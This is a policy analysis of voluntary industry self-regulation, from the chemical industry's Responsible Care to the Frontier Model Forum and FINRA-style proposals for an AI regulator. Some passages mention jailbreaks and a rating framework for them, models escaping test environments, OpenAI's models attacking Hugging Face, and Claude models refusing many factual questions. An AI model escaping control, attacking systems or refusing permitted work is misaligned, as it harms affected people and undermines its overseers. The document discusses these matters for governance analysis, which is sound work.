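Adverse selection occurs when an offer appeals most to the people its maker least wants, as when health insurance attracts those who expect to fall ill. A voluntary code has this problem if outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones, because membership then improves the reputation of both equally. Careless companies have more to gain, since they are more likely to face lawsuits, protests and inspections, and they can avoid the expense of compliance by signing the code and changing nothing. As more of them join, membership becomes a weaker sign that a company is careful, and careful companies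 have less reason to stay.

King and Lenox describe the result as a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike. After an accident, a member can argue that it was following accepted practice. A related problem is moral hazard, since a company that has joined faces less outside pressure and may relax.

Heavy polluters may also join because they have the most to learn. Leading firms may want them as members so they can press them to improve and show them how. Having many heavy polluters as members therefore does not prove that a programme has failed. The better test is whether companies cut pollution faster after joining than they otherwise would have.

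### Whether members cut pollution faster

King and Lenox could test this because federal law requires American factories above a certain size to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. They matched the reports from 1987 to 1996, which make up the Toxic Release Inventory, with employment figures. Their sample had 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants.

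A pound of one chemical may do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size. This avoids blaming a company for making a product that is dirty to produce, although plants in the same branch can still differ a lot.

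Members were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than other companies. They were also in dirtier branches of the industry and emitted more than was normal for those branches. This fits adverse selection, but the 1990 figures are weak evidence of it, because most of those companies presumably already belonged to the trade association when it imposed the code. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, and they too were dirtier than companies that stayed out, though by a smaller and less certain margin. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving, so the downward spiral that theory predicts had not begun.

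They compared members' yearly improvement with that of non-members in two ways:

- The first method adjusted for size, visibility, dependence on chemicals and existing emissions. Members improved more slowly than comparable non-members, and the difference was statistically significant.
- The second method also removed every fixed difference between companies, measured or not. Members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant. This method can learn only from companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them.

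King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. Non-members cut their emissions considerably faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at about the same rate. The programme may have contributed indirectly to the non-members' cuts by turning public attention towards companies outside it. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that Responsible Care had not caused.

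Neither method fully corrects for the fact that companies chose whether to join. A company might join because it expects to have trouble cutting pollution and wants protection from criticism. Its slow progress would then look like an effect of the programme, even though it would have been slow anyway.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve this problem. They also criticised the older study's output data, which came partly from a figure that plants calculated inconsistently. A plant whose output fell by 20% might report 0.8, 8 or 80. They measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee from 1988 to 2001 at 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies.

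Their method relies on companies joining Responsible Care as a whole, while each plant pollutes separately. If Dow Chemical faces strong local pressure at a plant in New Jersey, for example, it has more reason to join, and joining would also make its Louisiana plant a member. The pressure in New Jersey does not directly reduce pollution in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could therefore use conditions at a company's other plants to predict membership, then test whether predicted membership was associated with lower pollution at the plant in question. For companies with a single plant, they used other predictors, including whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed.

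A simple comparison linked membership to about 20% more pollution per employee. After correcting for which companies had joined, the estimate fell to between 3% and 5% and was not statistically significant. Much of the original difference therefore came from which companies had joined, which is better evidence of adverse selection than the membership figures alone. In the main estimate, the plausible range ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, and some versions showed a significant increase of 7% to 9%. Only about 1% of participating plants had a significant reduction attributable to the programme under the model.

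The version they published in 2013 had a larger sample, of 3,278 plants, and a worse result for Responsible Care. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, at a time when pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year. The size of the effect depends on the sample and the method. The method also assumes that companies don't transfer cleaner technology between their plants. That is a strong assumption about firms in a programme meant to spread good practice, although the statistical tests did not contradict it. The claim that membership made pollution worse is therefore less certain than the claim that it brought no average reduction, on which both research teams agree.

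### What outside certification changed

The association began adding checks in 1996 with a voluntary peer review. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, explain that the reviewers verified that a company had suitable management systems. They did not look for legal violations or measure emissions.

By 2002 government rules covered 75% of the activities in the original codes, up from 13% in 1988, and membership no longer distinguished a company much. That year the association announced a new system. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that Yosie, the programme's vice-president, when asked about Lenox's research, said a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005 independent auditors had to certify each company after visiting its headquarters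 and some of its plants. Every member had to complete the audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

Certification made it harder to pretend to have a management system, but it did not require companies to meet any emissions limit. Auditors checked whether a company had procedures for setting goals, measuring progress and correcting mistakes, so a company with modest goals could pass if its procedures were in order.

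In the published version of their paper, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared how emissions changed at members' and non-members' plants when certification began, using much the same method as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger to correct for companies choosing to join. They found no discernible average effect. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied the likelihood and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so their study could easily have missed a modest improvement. The emissions result is harder to dismiss because every plant in the sample has emissions to measure.

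Outside audits may still be useful despite these results. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies which found that plants certified under ISO 14001, the international standard on which the ACC modelled its certificate, cut pollution more than other plants. But companies choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, while the ACC imposed certification on all its members at once, so audits may work better for companies that already want to improve.

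### The defenders' case

Responsible Care was meant to prevent accidents like Bhopal as well as to reduce toxic emissions. The strongest evidence for the programme concerns accidents, and it comes from the same two economists who found no reduction in pollution.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or sent three to hospital. Plants owned by Responsible Care members had 1.59 such accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants, according to the slides for their talk *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* But members' plants also tended to be larger and more hazardous. To correct for this, they used clean-air rules that force companies to cut certain hazardous pollutants. A company already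 subject to these rules could join Responsible Care at little extra cost, and the equipment that captures such pollutants does not prevent falls or explosions. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%.

That figure is probably too high. It is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents. The model's estimates are also inconsistent. They imply that without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants but 6.70 of the kinds most closely related to the codes and to chemical processes, which is impossible because the second group is part of the first. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.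 This is much smaller, but they value it at $180 million a year.

They also offer a plausible reason why a code could reduce accidents but not pollution. Chief executives had to sign the safety reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings, which directed their attention to safety. Workers have their own reasons to cooperate, and a company with fewer accidents saves on liability and insurance. Cutting emissions often requires new equipment, and many of the chemicals were not regulated, so a company might gain nothing by spending the money. If this is right, a code without sanctions can prompt companies to do what is already profitable, but it will not make them spend money for the public's benefit.

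The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports a third consecutive year of record-low injury rates among members' employees and a 24% reduction in the most serious class of process accidents. Its *ACC Members Are Safer and Cleaner Than Ever Before* (2024) says that members are three times safer than the chemical business overall. The companies report these data themselves, and the comparison does not show the programme's effect, because large firms with well-funded safety departments might be safer than the rest of the industry even without it. Rates of ordinary injuries are also a poor guide to the risk of a rare, very large release.

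Responsible Care seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the programme began. Defenders can take this as a sign that outsiders had good reason to trust the programme, while critics object that companies gained this protection without cutting their pollution.

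### What real inspections would add

Responsible Care has had outside auditors since 2005, but it still differs from a programme with real inspections, partly in what the inspectors judge. An auditor who certifies management systems mainly establishes that a procedure exists, while experienced people who watch a crew at work, as in peer evaluation, may notice that the crew ignores a well-written procedure.

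Another difference is the penalty for a bad result. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties, such as a government agency, an independent certifier or, through publicity, the press. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. The ACC could threaten only expulsion, and companies had little reason to believe it would follow through.

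The evidence does not prove that missing penalties caused the failure. King and Lenox acknowledge that they studied a single case, and that nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition, which make cooperation easier. But certification offers a partial test, because it added outside checks to the same programme in the same industry. It did not change emissions.

Outsiders discovered the problem only because the law required every large plant to report its emissions, whether or not its owner belonged to the programme. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. It would also be almost impossible for AI developers' voluntary commitments, because no comparable public measure exists.

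## The Frontier Model Forum and shared funding for safety research

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest equivalent among AI developers to the nuclear and chemical bodies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it as a non-profit in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In June 2026 its executive director named the same six members in the *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. The Forum writes guidance on safety practices, supports research and passes warnings between its members. It focuses on the most serious risks, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

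xAI is the most conspicuous non-member of the Frontier Model Forum. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that every other major frontier developer belongs, but this is true only of American companies, since Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are also outside. The technical requirement for joining is fairly low. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can be months behind the leader and still qualify. xAI would probably meet this requirement, but it is not clear whether it has chosen not to join or would fail the other conditions.

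### What the Forum can require of a member

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out the conditions for joining. A company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that these reviews may lead it to delay or suspend a release. It must support outside research and evaluation. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

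A company must therefore provide some evidence before it joins, which is more than Responsible Care required of chemical producers at first. But the Forum has published no procedure for checking that members still meet the conditions, and no penalty for those that do not. It has no stated power to inspect a developer, demand a test result or hold back a model. A company meets the condition on review if its process could delay a release, even if it never does. OpenAI and Google were both members when they released models without safety reports in April 2025, and the Forum's list of publications includes no response.

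The Forum's board gives it little more authority. Each voting member appoints one director, and outsiders have no seats. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), four of the six directors worked in policy or public affairs at their companies, and none was a chief executive or the head of a safety research team. INPO's board consists mostly of chief executives, who can order a plant to make changes. A head of policy can take a request back to the company but probably cannot change a launch date.

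The Forum is also small, and is funded by its members' fees. It received $2 million in dues in the year to June 2024 and spent about $1 million, including roughly $200,000 on lawyers, according to Siviq, a website that republishes the tax returns of American non-profits. The executive director started in October 2023 and hired the first employee the following March. Revenue reached $3 million in the 2025 financial year. The Forum does not state its fee, but a flat $500,000 each would fit both the $2 million from four founders and the $3 million from six members. A budget of that size might support a dozen people. INPO's budget comes to about $5 million per member, ten times the Forum's budget per member.

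Thomas argues that Congress should make membership in the Forum compulsory and put it under government supervision. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that three of the Forum's founders plan a separate standards body, so they may be moving some of the Forum's work elsewhere.

### Shared guidance and shared warnings

By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. The technical reports cover how to test for dangerous capabilities, where to set the thresholds that trigger extra precautions, what those precautions might be, how to use outside assessors, and how to manage cyber risk. They record some of what safety staff at six companies know, which helps if those staff leave. No inspector visits member companies to check whether they follow the reports.

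A more recent project comes closer to a common measure. A jailbreak is a repeatable way of getting past a model's safeguards, and developers have had no agreed way to rate how serious one is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, open for comment until 21 December 2026, combines four scores: how much capability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of tasks it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The Forum plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If they do, a safety team could use the ratings to argue for fixing one flaw before another, and outsiders could compare failures at different companies.

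In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to warn one another privately about flaws in models or their safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum says the exchanges have led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it has published no examples that an outsider could check.

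Sharing under the Forum's agreement is voluntary, without the deadlines and follow-up inspections that INPO imposes. A flaw discovered at one developer helps the others only if that developer chooses to report it and the others choose to respond. Information is also shared only among members, so a warning would not have reached Hugging Face, a non-member that OpenAI's models attacked in July 2026. The Forum plans to try sharing with some non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

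Members have cooperated most visibly where safety and profit coincide. In April 2026 the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of theirs. Such copying is a safety concern because the copy can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. According to one of the newspaper's sources, US officials also estimate that it costs American developers billions of dollars a year. The case is good evidence that competitors can exchange sensitive information when all of them are victims, but much weaker evidence that a developer would volunteer embarrassing information about itself.

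The agreement may not even cover the most embarrassing kind. A model that escapes its test environment would presumably count as a capability of concern, but a test that managers skipped, or an objection they overruled, fits none of the three categories well. Yet these are the events that would reveal normalization of deviance. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, argues that near misses are usually better suited to voluntary sharing than to mandatory reporting, because companies that fear a penalty will share less. INPO makes a similar case for confidentiality, but its members must report.

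### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023 the Forum's founders set up the AI Safety Fund to pay for research outside their companies. They funded it jointly with four philanthropic donors: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and the Estonian technology investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund began with just over $10 million. The Forum now puts it at $12 million but has not said how much of this came from the companies.

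The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund at first. The first round, in 2024, gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biological risks, other dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by models. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. In November 2025 the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions a rigorous review but doesn't name the reviewers or give their criteria. The call for proposals had closed in January, so applicants waited about ten months, which is a long time in a field where a test can become too easy within a year.

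The change of manager matters because some of the grants pay for tests of the donors' own models. Meridian, an outside organisation, used to manage the grants. The Forum, whose directors all represent developers, now awards them. There is no sign that it has favoured lenient researchers, and the second round included Apollo Research and FAR.AI, which look for deception and other failures in models. But a researcher who hopes for another grant might hesitate to publish harsh findings, and independent reviewers would cost the Forum little.

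The best-known result is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed. Its 322 questions, many with original photographs or microscope images, cover problems that arise in laboratory work on viruses. A model that answers them well could help someone whose experiment has gone wrong, which textbooks rarely do. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use the test. Another grant paid Nemesys Insights to write about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, which were still being reviewed for hazardous information at the end of 2025. Both organisations received further grants in the second round.

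The two rounds total about $9.2 million, which would leave less than $3 million before running costs. In August 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still listed only these rounds and mentioned no new contributions. According to the page, the remaining money was reserved for narrow projects on urgent problems.

### How the fund compares

The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, runs a scheme that has already grown larger, the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research. Cummings (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* that the project's first round gave £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also gave support. A second round, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million, was due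 that summer.

The first round alone was worth roughly three times the whole AI Safety Fund. OpenAI's contribution was more than double the Forum's annual revenue, which suggests that the Forum's members could afford to give it more. Companies may prefer a public scheme because it is more credible or because governments share the cost. A public scheme also gives companies less influence over the choice of research that may criticise their models.

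Both schemes are tiny compared with what the industry spends on growth. According to the Hindustan Times, leading American developers and their partners had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure by April 2026. Even $200 billion would be more than 16,000 times the size of the AI Safety Fund.

This comparison is a little unfair, because developers spend much more on safety inside their own companies than they give to outside research. Good research also does not always need large amounts of computing power, and SecureBio's test cost a tiny fraction of the price of training a frontier model. But developers have so far paid very little into the shared funds, which are the clearest evidence of what they will pay for work that benefits their rivals as much as themselves.

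### Why a joint fund is hard to hold together

Suppose five equal companies can each buy a unit of safety research that costs 1 and is worth 0.3 to every company, whoever pays for it. No company will buy it alone, because it would pay 1 and get back 0.3. Yet the research is worth 1.5 to the five together. If they split the cost equally, each pays 0.2 and has a net gain of 0.1.

| Companies paying | Value to them together | Cost to each | Net result for each |
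|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | −0.03 |

If one company leaves, the other four still gain by continuing. The company that left gains the most, because it receives 0.3 and pays nothing. But if a second company leaves, the remaining three would pay more than they get back, so the fund closes and no one receives anything.

This gives the last four some reason to stay, because each gains 0.05 while the fund exists and would lose it by leaving. But that holds only if each believes the others would close the fund if it left, and every company would prefer to be the first to leave. xAI is in roughly that position, since its staff can use the Virology Capabilities Test although the company did not help pay for it.

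The example also leaves out the benefit to the public. Research worth only 0.9 in total to three companies may be worth far more to everyone an accident could harm. If a government or foundation paid a quarter of the cost, the companies would pay 0.25 each and again gain more than they spent. This is a good argument for the mixed funding that both schemes use. A compulsory levy, for example on computing power, would go further because companies could not opt out.

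Some safety work needs no shared funding because it improves the product of the company doing it. Suppose the company gains an extra 0.8 from customers who want a more reliable model. Its return rises to 1.1, so it will pay the whole cost itself. Defences against jailbreaks may often be like this, since business customers want them. A test of whether a model can help with dangerous virus experiments has less commercial value, and its most important result might be a reason to delay a launch. Shared money is better spent on work like this, which is where the AI Safety Fund has mostly spent its money.

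Rivalry can weaken companies' reasons to fund shared safety research. If a competitor's failure sends customers to the other companies, research that makes everyone safer removes that advantage. Suppose this reduces the value of the research to each company from 0.3 to 0.2. The five together then gain exactly what they spend, so none has a reason to take part. But a large enough accident might turn the public and the government against every developer. Companies therefore have more reason to pool money to prevent catastrophes than to prevent ordinary failures, which fits the Forum's narrow focus.

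A fund can also discourage companies from leaving by sharing its results only with those that pay. In the example, a company that left would then get nothing instead of 0.3, so all five would do best to stay. The Forum restricts its information-sharing in the same way, which may help explain why that work is still expanding while the AI Safety Fund is running down. The drawback is that the developer with the weakest safety work may be left out, and its models could harm people who had no say in the matter.

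### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic shared safety work rather than funding, with each running its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards for the tests, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, apparently because of uncertainty about the answers.

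Exchanges like this limit free riding better than a fund does, because if one company stops testing, the other can stop too. They also have each model tested by people who did not build it and have different habits, which makes it more likely that someone will notice what the developer's staff have come to overlook. The testers gain experience with an unfamiliar system and, when they compare findings, learn how another company designs its tests.

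But the models were already on sale, so no launch depended on the results. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish a report on its own models, which may have made both less critical. The arrangement becomes cumbersome as more companies join. Six developers testing each other in pairs would need 15 agreements, and each would have to open its models to five rivals. A common body could set the terms once and draw testers from all the members, much as INPO does for its inspections.

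### Expertise beside the developers and inside them

Grants to outsiders mainly build expertise at organizations other than the developers. The second round of the AI Safety Fund went to universities, non-profits and specialist firms, whose staff gained experience designing the tests. This is valuable because their knowledge remains available when a developer dissolves a team, and because independent testers can report results that an employee might not be free to publish.

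The developers get the finished test and perhaps a paper. A developer's employee who runs the Virology Capabilities Test learns how a model scored, but not what the test's designers learned from discarding bad questions or seeing a model reach the right answer for the wrong reason. A grant also doesn't give that employee any more power to delay a release. The Forum's working groups do more to pass on tacit knowledge, because they bring members' staff together with outside specialists. The groups on biological risk have met every two months.

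The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) is an older example of research funded jointly by an industry. American utilities founded it in 1972, when Congress was considering a federal research agency paid for by a charge on electricity. It is an independent non-profit with a budget of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, funded largely by the companies that use its work. Utility staff sit on the committees that advise on its research, so the people who will use the results help choose the problems it studies.

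EPRI also runs laboratories. At its centre in Charlotte, North Carolina, people who inspect nuclear plants for cracks practise on sample pipes and welds with known flaws, which they have to find to qualify. The companies share the cost of equipment that few would buy alone.

An equivalent for AI might be a secure test site, where staff from several developers could try to make models misbehave without any risk of the models reaching the internet. New testers could practise on models with planted faults, so their supervisors would know how many they had missed. The Hugging Face attack gave developers a practical reason to share the cost of stronger containment. But a single site would be a tempting target for thieves, and a flaw in its methods would mislead every company that relied on it, so developers would probably need to keep some tests of their own.

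Borrowing staff from developers would do the most to build skill and institutional memory. Thomas suggests that developers lend safety researchers to technical committees, much as utilities lend staff to INPO. Senior researchers at AI companies are paid so much that one from each of the Forum's six members could cost about as much as its entire budget. The companies would also worry more than utilities do about what their employees might reveal to competitors.

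Training posts would be cheaper. A new researcher could spend six months each at a developer, an outside testing group and a government institute, and learn how all three look for danger. Some would then take better-paid jobs making models more capable, so funders would have to track how many stayed in safety work.

Shared safety research needs steady funding to last. Regulated utilities could often pass the cost of the Electric Power Research Institute's (EPRI) research on to their customers. When parts of the electricity market opened to competition in the 1990s, many utilities cut their contributions, and EPRI began letting members pay only for the programmes they wanted. AI developers already compete more fiercely than those utilities did, and the Forum asks new members for three years of support, about the length of a single research project.

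## Proposals for a frontier AI regulator modelled on FINRA

The Frontier Model Forum cannot inspect or penalise its members, and xAI does not belong to it. In 2026 several proposals aimed to address both problems by creating a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Their backers included the head of Google DeepMind and the US Treasury secretary.

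FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), meaning that its industry funds it and it writes and enforces the industry's rules. Unlike INPO, which works alongside a government regulator, FINRA works under one. Its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and can overturn its decisions.

### How FINRA works

A brokerage firm has to join FINRA before it can trade securities in the United States, and its representatives have to register individually. FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered people. Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy notes in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that the 1934 securities law left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, and that Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983.

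Industry fees fund FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion a year, which is almost as large as the SEC's, according to Thomas. FINRA drafts the rules on its members' conduct, including how they supervise employees, keep records and prevent fraud. A minor rule change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it while the public comments. A major change first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months.

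FINRA's staff examine firms and investigate suspected violations. They can fine a firm, make it compensate its customers, and suspend or permanently bar firms and individuals. Anyone who objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

The government's role in securities self-regulation has grown over time. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the 1930s, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". In 1975, after self-regulation had left gaps, Congress required SEC approval or review for many more rules and disciplinary decisions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that government control over an AI version might grow in the same way until it was effectively a government agency.

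### FINRA's record

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had a clear success in the 1970s. It built a national clearing system to settle what each party owed after shares were traded outside the exchanges, and it set up Nasdaq to automate that trading. This account is FINRA's own, but Nasdaq's later growth into one of the world's largest stock exchanges supports it. The episode is good evidence that an industry-funded body can build shared systems that no single firm would supply, but weaker evidence that such a body polices its members well.

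The same market also had a serious failure of oversight. In 1994, when share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, reported that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted a price in odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at the customers' expense. The NASD was supposed to police the dealers but had not stopped the practice. According to Thomas, the SEC responded by requiring a more diverse board with seats reserved for the public. As with Responsible Care, outsiders exposed the problem by analysing data that the industry could not withhold.

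FINRA also missed Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, which collapsed in 2008, and set up an office for whistleblowers afterwards. Thomas argues that Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers, whereas a supervisor could watch a handful of AI developers closely. But Madoff was prominent, as a former chairman of Nasdaq, and regulators may have trusted him because they knew him. The same could happen with AI developers, since people in a small industry tend to know each other.

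Assessments of the overall record differ. The SEC has compared SROs with the alternatives several times and concluded that their expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh the risk of capture. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sees "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with SEC oversight. Every American broker has to belong to FINRA, so there is no outside group for comparison, and the same is true of INPO.

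### Four proposals between April and July

Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, made the first proposal in April. He wanted Congress to turn the Frontier Model Forum into a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO). Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adopted the structure in June under the name Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO). On 14 July Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, argued for a similar standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Three days later Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House was reviewing.

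| | Thomas, April | Google, June | Hassabis, July | Bessent's plan, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Companies above set levels of computing, revenue and research spending | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, until a test of capability replaces that figure | Any model that scores high enough on set benchmarks, from any country | Advanced AI models; exact limits not reported |
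| **Tests** | Weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, with more tests for models that score high | At first, yearly checks that a company follows its own safety framework; later, audits of models | Cyber, biological and other risks, including deception | Undecided |
| **Board** | One seat per company, plus independent directors | Independent directors and industry | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not reported |
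| **Funding** | Fees from developers | Industry | Mostly industry | Undecided |
| **Supervisor** | A new agency | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal government, no agency named | SEC |
| **Voluntary or compulsory** | Compulsory by law | Audits voluntary at first; audits of models could become compulsory | Voluntary review, then a required pass | Not reported |

In an example Thomas gives of his version, a developer whose model scored above a threshold on a test of biological risk would have to run a set of further tests before release. If the results were poor, the developer would have to strengthen the model's safeguards or not release it. If the developer released the model anyway, the SRO could suspend it and impose a fine with the force of federal law. The rules could also require developers to spend a minimum share of revenue on safety and to test models for a minimum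 period. The minimum period would have prevented the cut in testing time from months to days that the Financial Times reported at OpenAI.

Under Google's version, auditors would at first only compare a developer's conduct with its own published framework, using a predefined set of documents such as model cards, which describe a model's tests and limits. The company could correct problems before the auditors finished their report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Walker (2026) calls the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. The scheme resembles the management-system certification that the chemical industry adopted in 2005, after which members' emissions fell no faster than other companies'. Google intends to have the models themselves audited once common standards exist, but it sets no date.

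Hassabis's proposed body would start by testing models, which developers would submit up to 30 days before release. It would replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter, and would eventually write its own, keeping them secret so that developers could not train models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger were great enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) treats screening models and coordinating a slowdown as the body's two main powers.

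The weak point of his plan is the move from voluntary to compulsory testing. Models would have to pass before they could be sold in the United States once the testing had proved "effective and robust", but he does not say who would decide that. A developer that expected to fail could argue that the tests were not ready, and with new tests every quarter, some would always be unproven. Until testing becomes compulsory, he hopes companies will join for the prestige, since only leading developers would qualify for review. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told TechCentral that a standard which companies may ignore is only "a suggestion". He noted that international bodies that oversee banking and combat money laundering worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

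The administration's interest followed government interventions in June that Anthropic and OpenAI considered excessive. The Commerce Department had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI had changed its Sol model at the government's request. According to Eastland and Cook, the plan was meant to make such decisions more predictable and to let Wall Street and Silicon Valley help set the standards. President Trump had not yet reviewed it. A new regulator would not guarantee predictability, because the government would keep the export-control powers it used in June.

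Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised Hassabis's essay, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. In September the administration was reportedly still considering one. Meanwhile, several developers have begun to form a standards body that has no supervisor.

### The case for a government agency

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to decide whether a model can be released. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), his proposal differs from Hassabis's mainly in timing and authority, because Amodei's agency could block a release from its first day, without a voluntary stage.

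OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* also starts with government, arguing that voluntary commitments and individual company policies are not enough. OpenAI would turn existing and pending state laws into a federal framework, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", as the Institute for Security and Technology explains. It would build technical expertise around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. Altman has since told Politico that he wants a "lighter touch", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026).

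A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn would give the government narrower powers than the comparison with the FAA suggests. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could stop a model only if it could foresee a near-term disaster that would cause losses above $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to act, whereas the FAA can ground an aircraft on its own authority.

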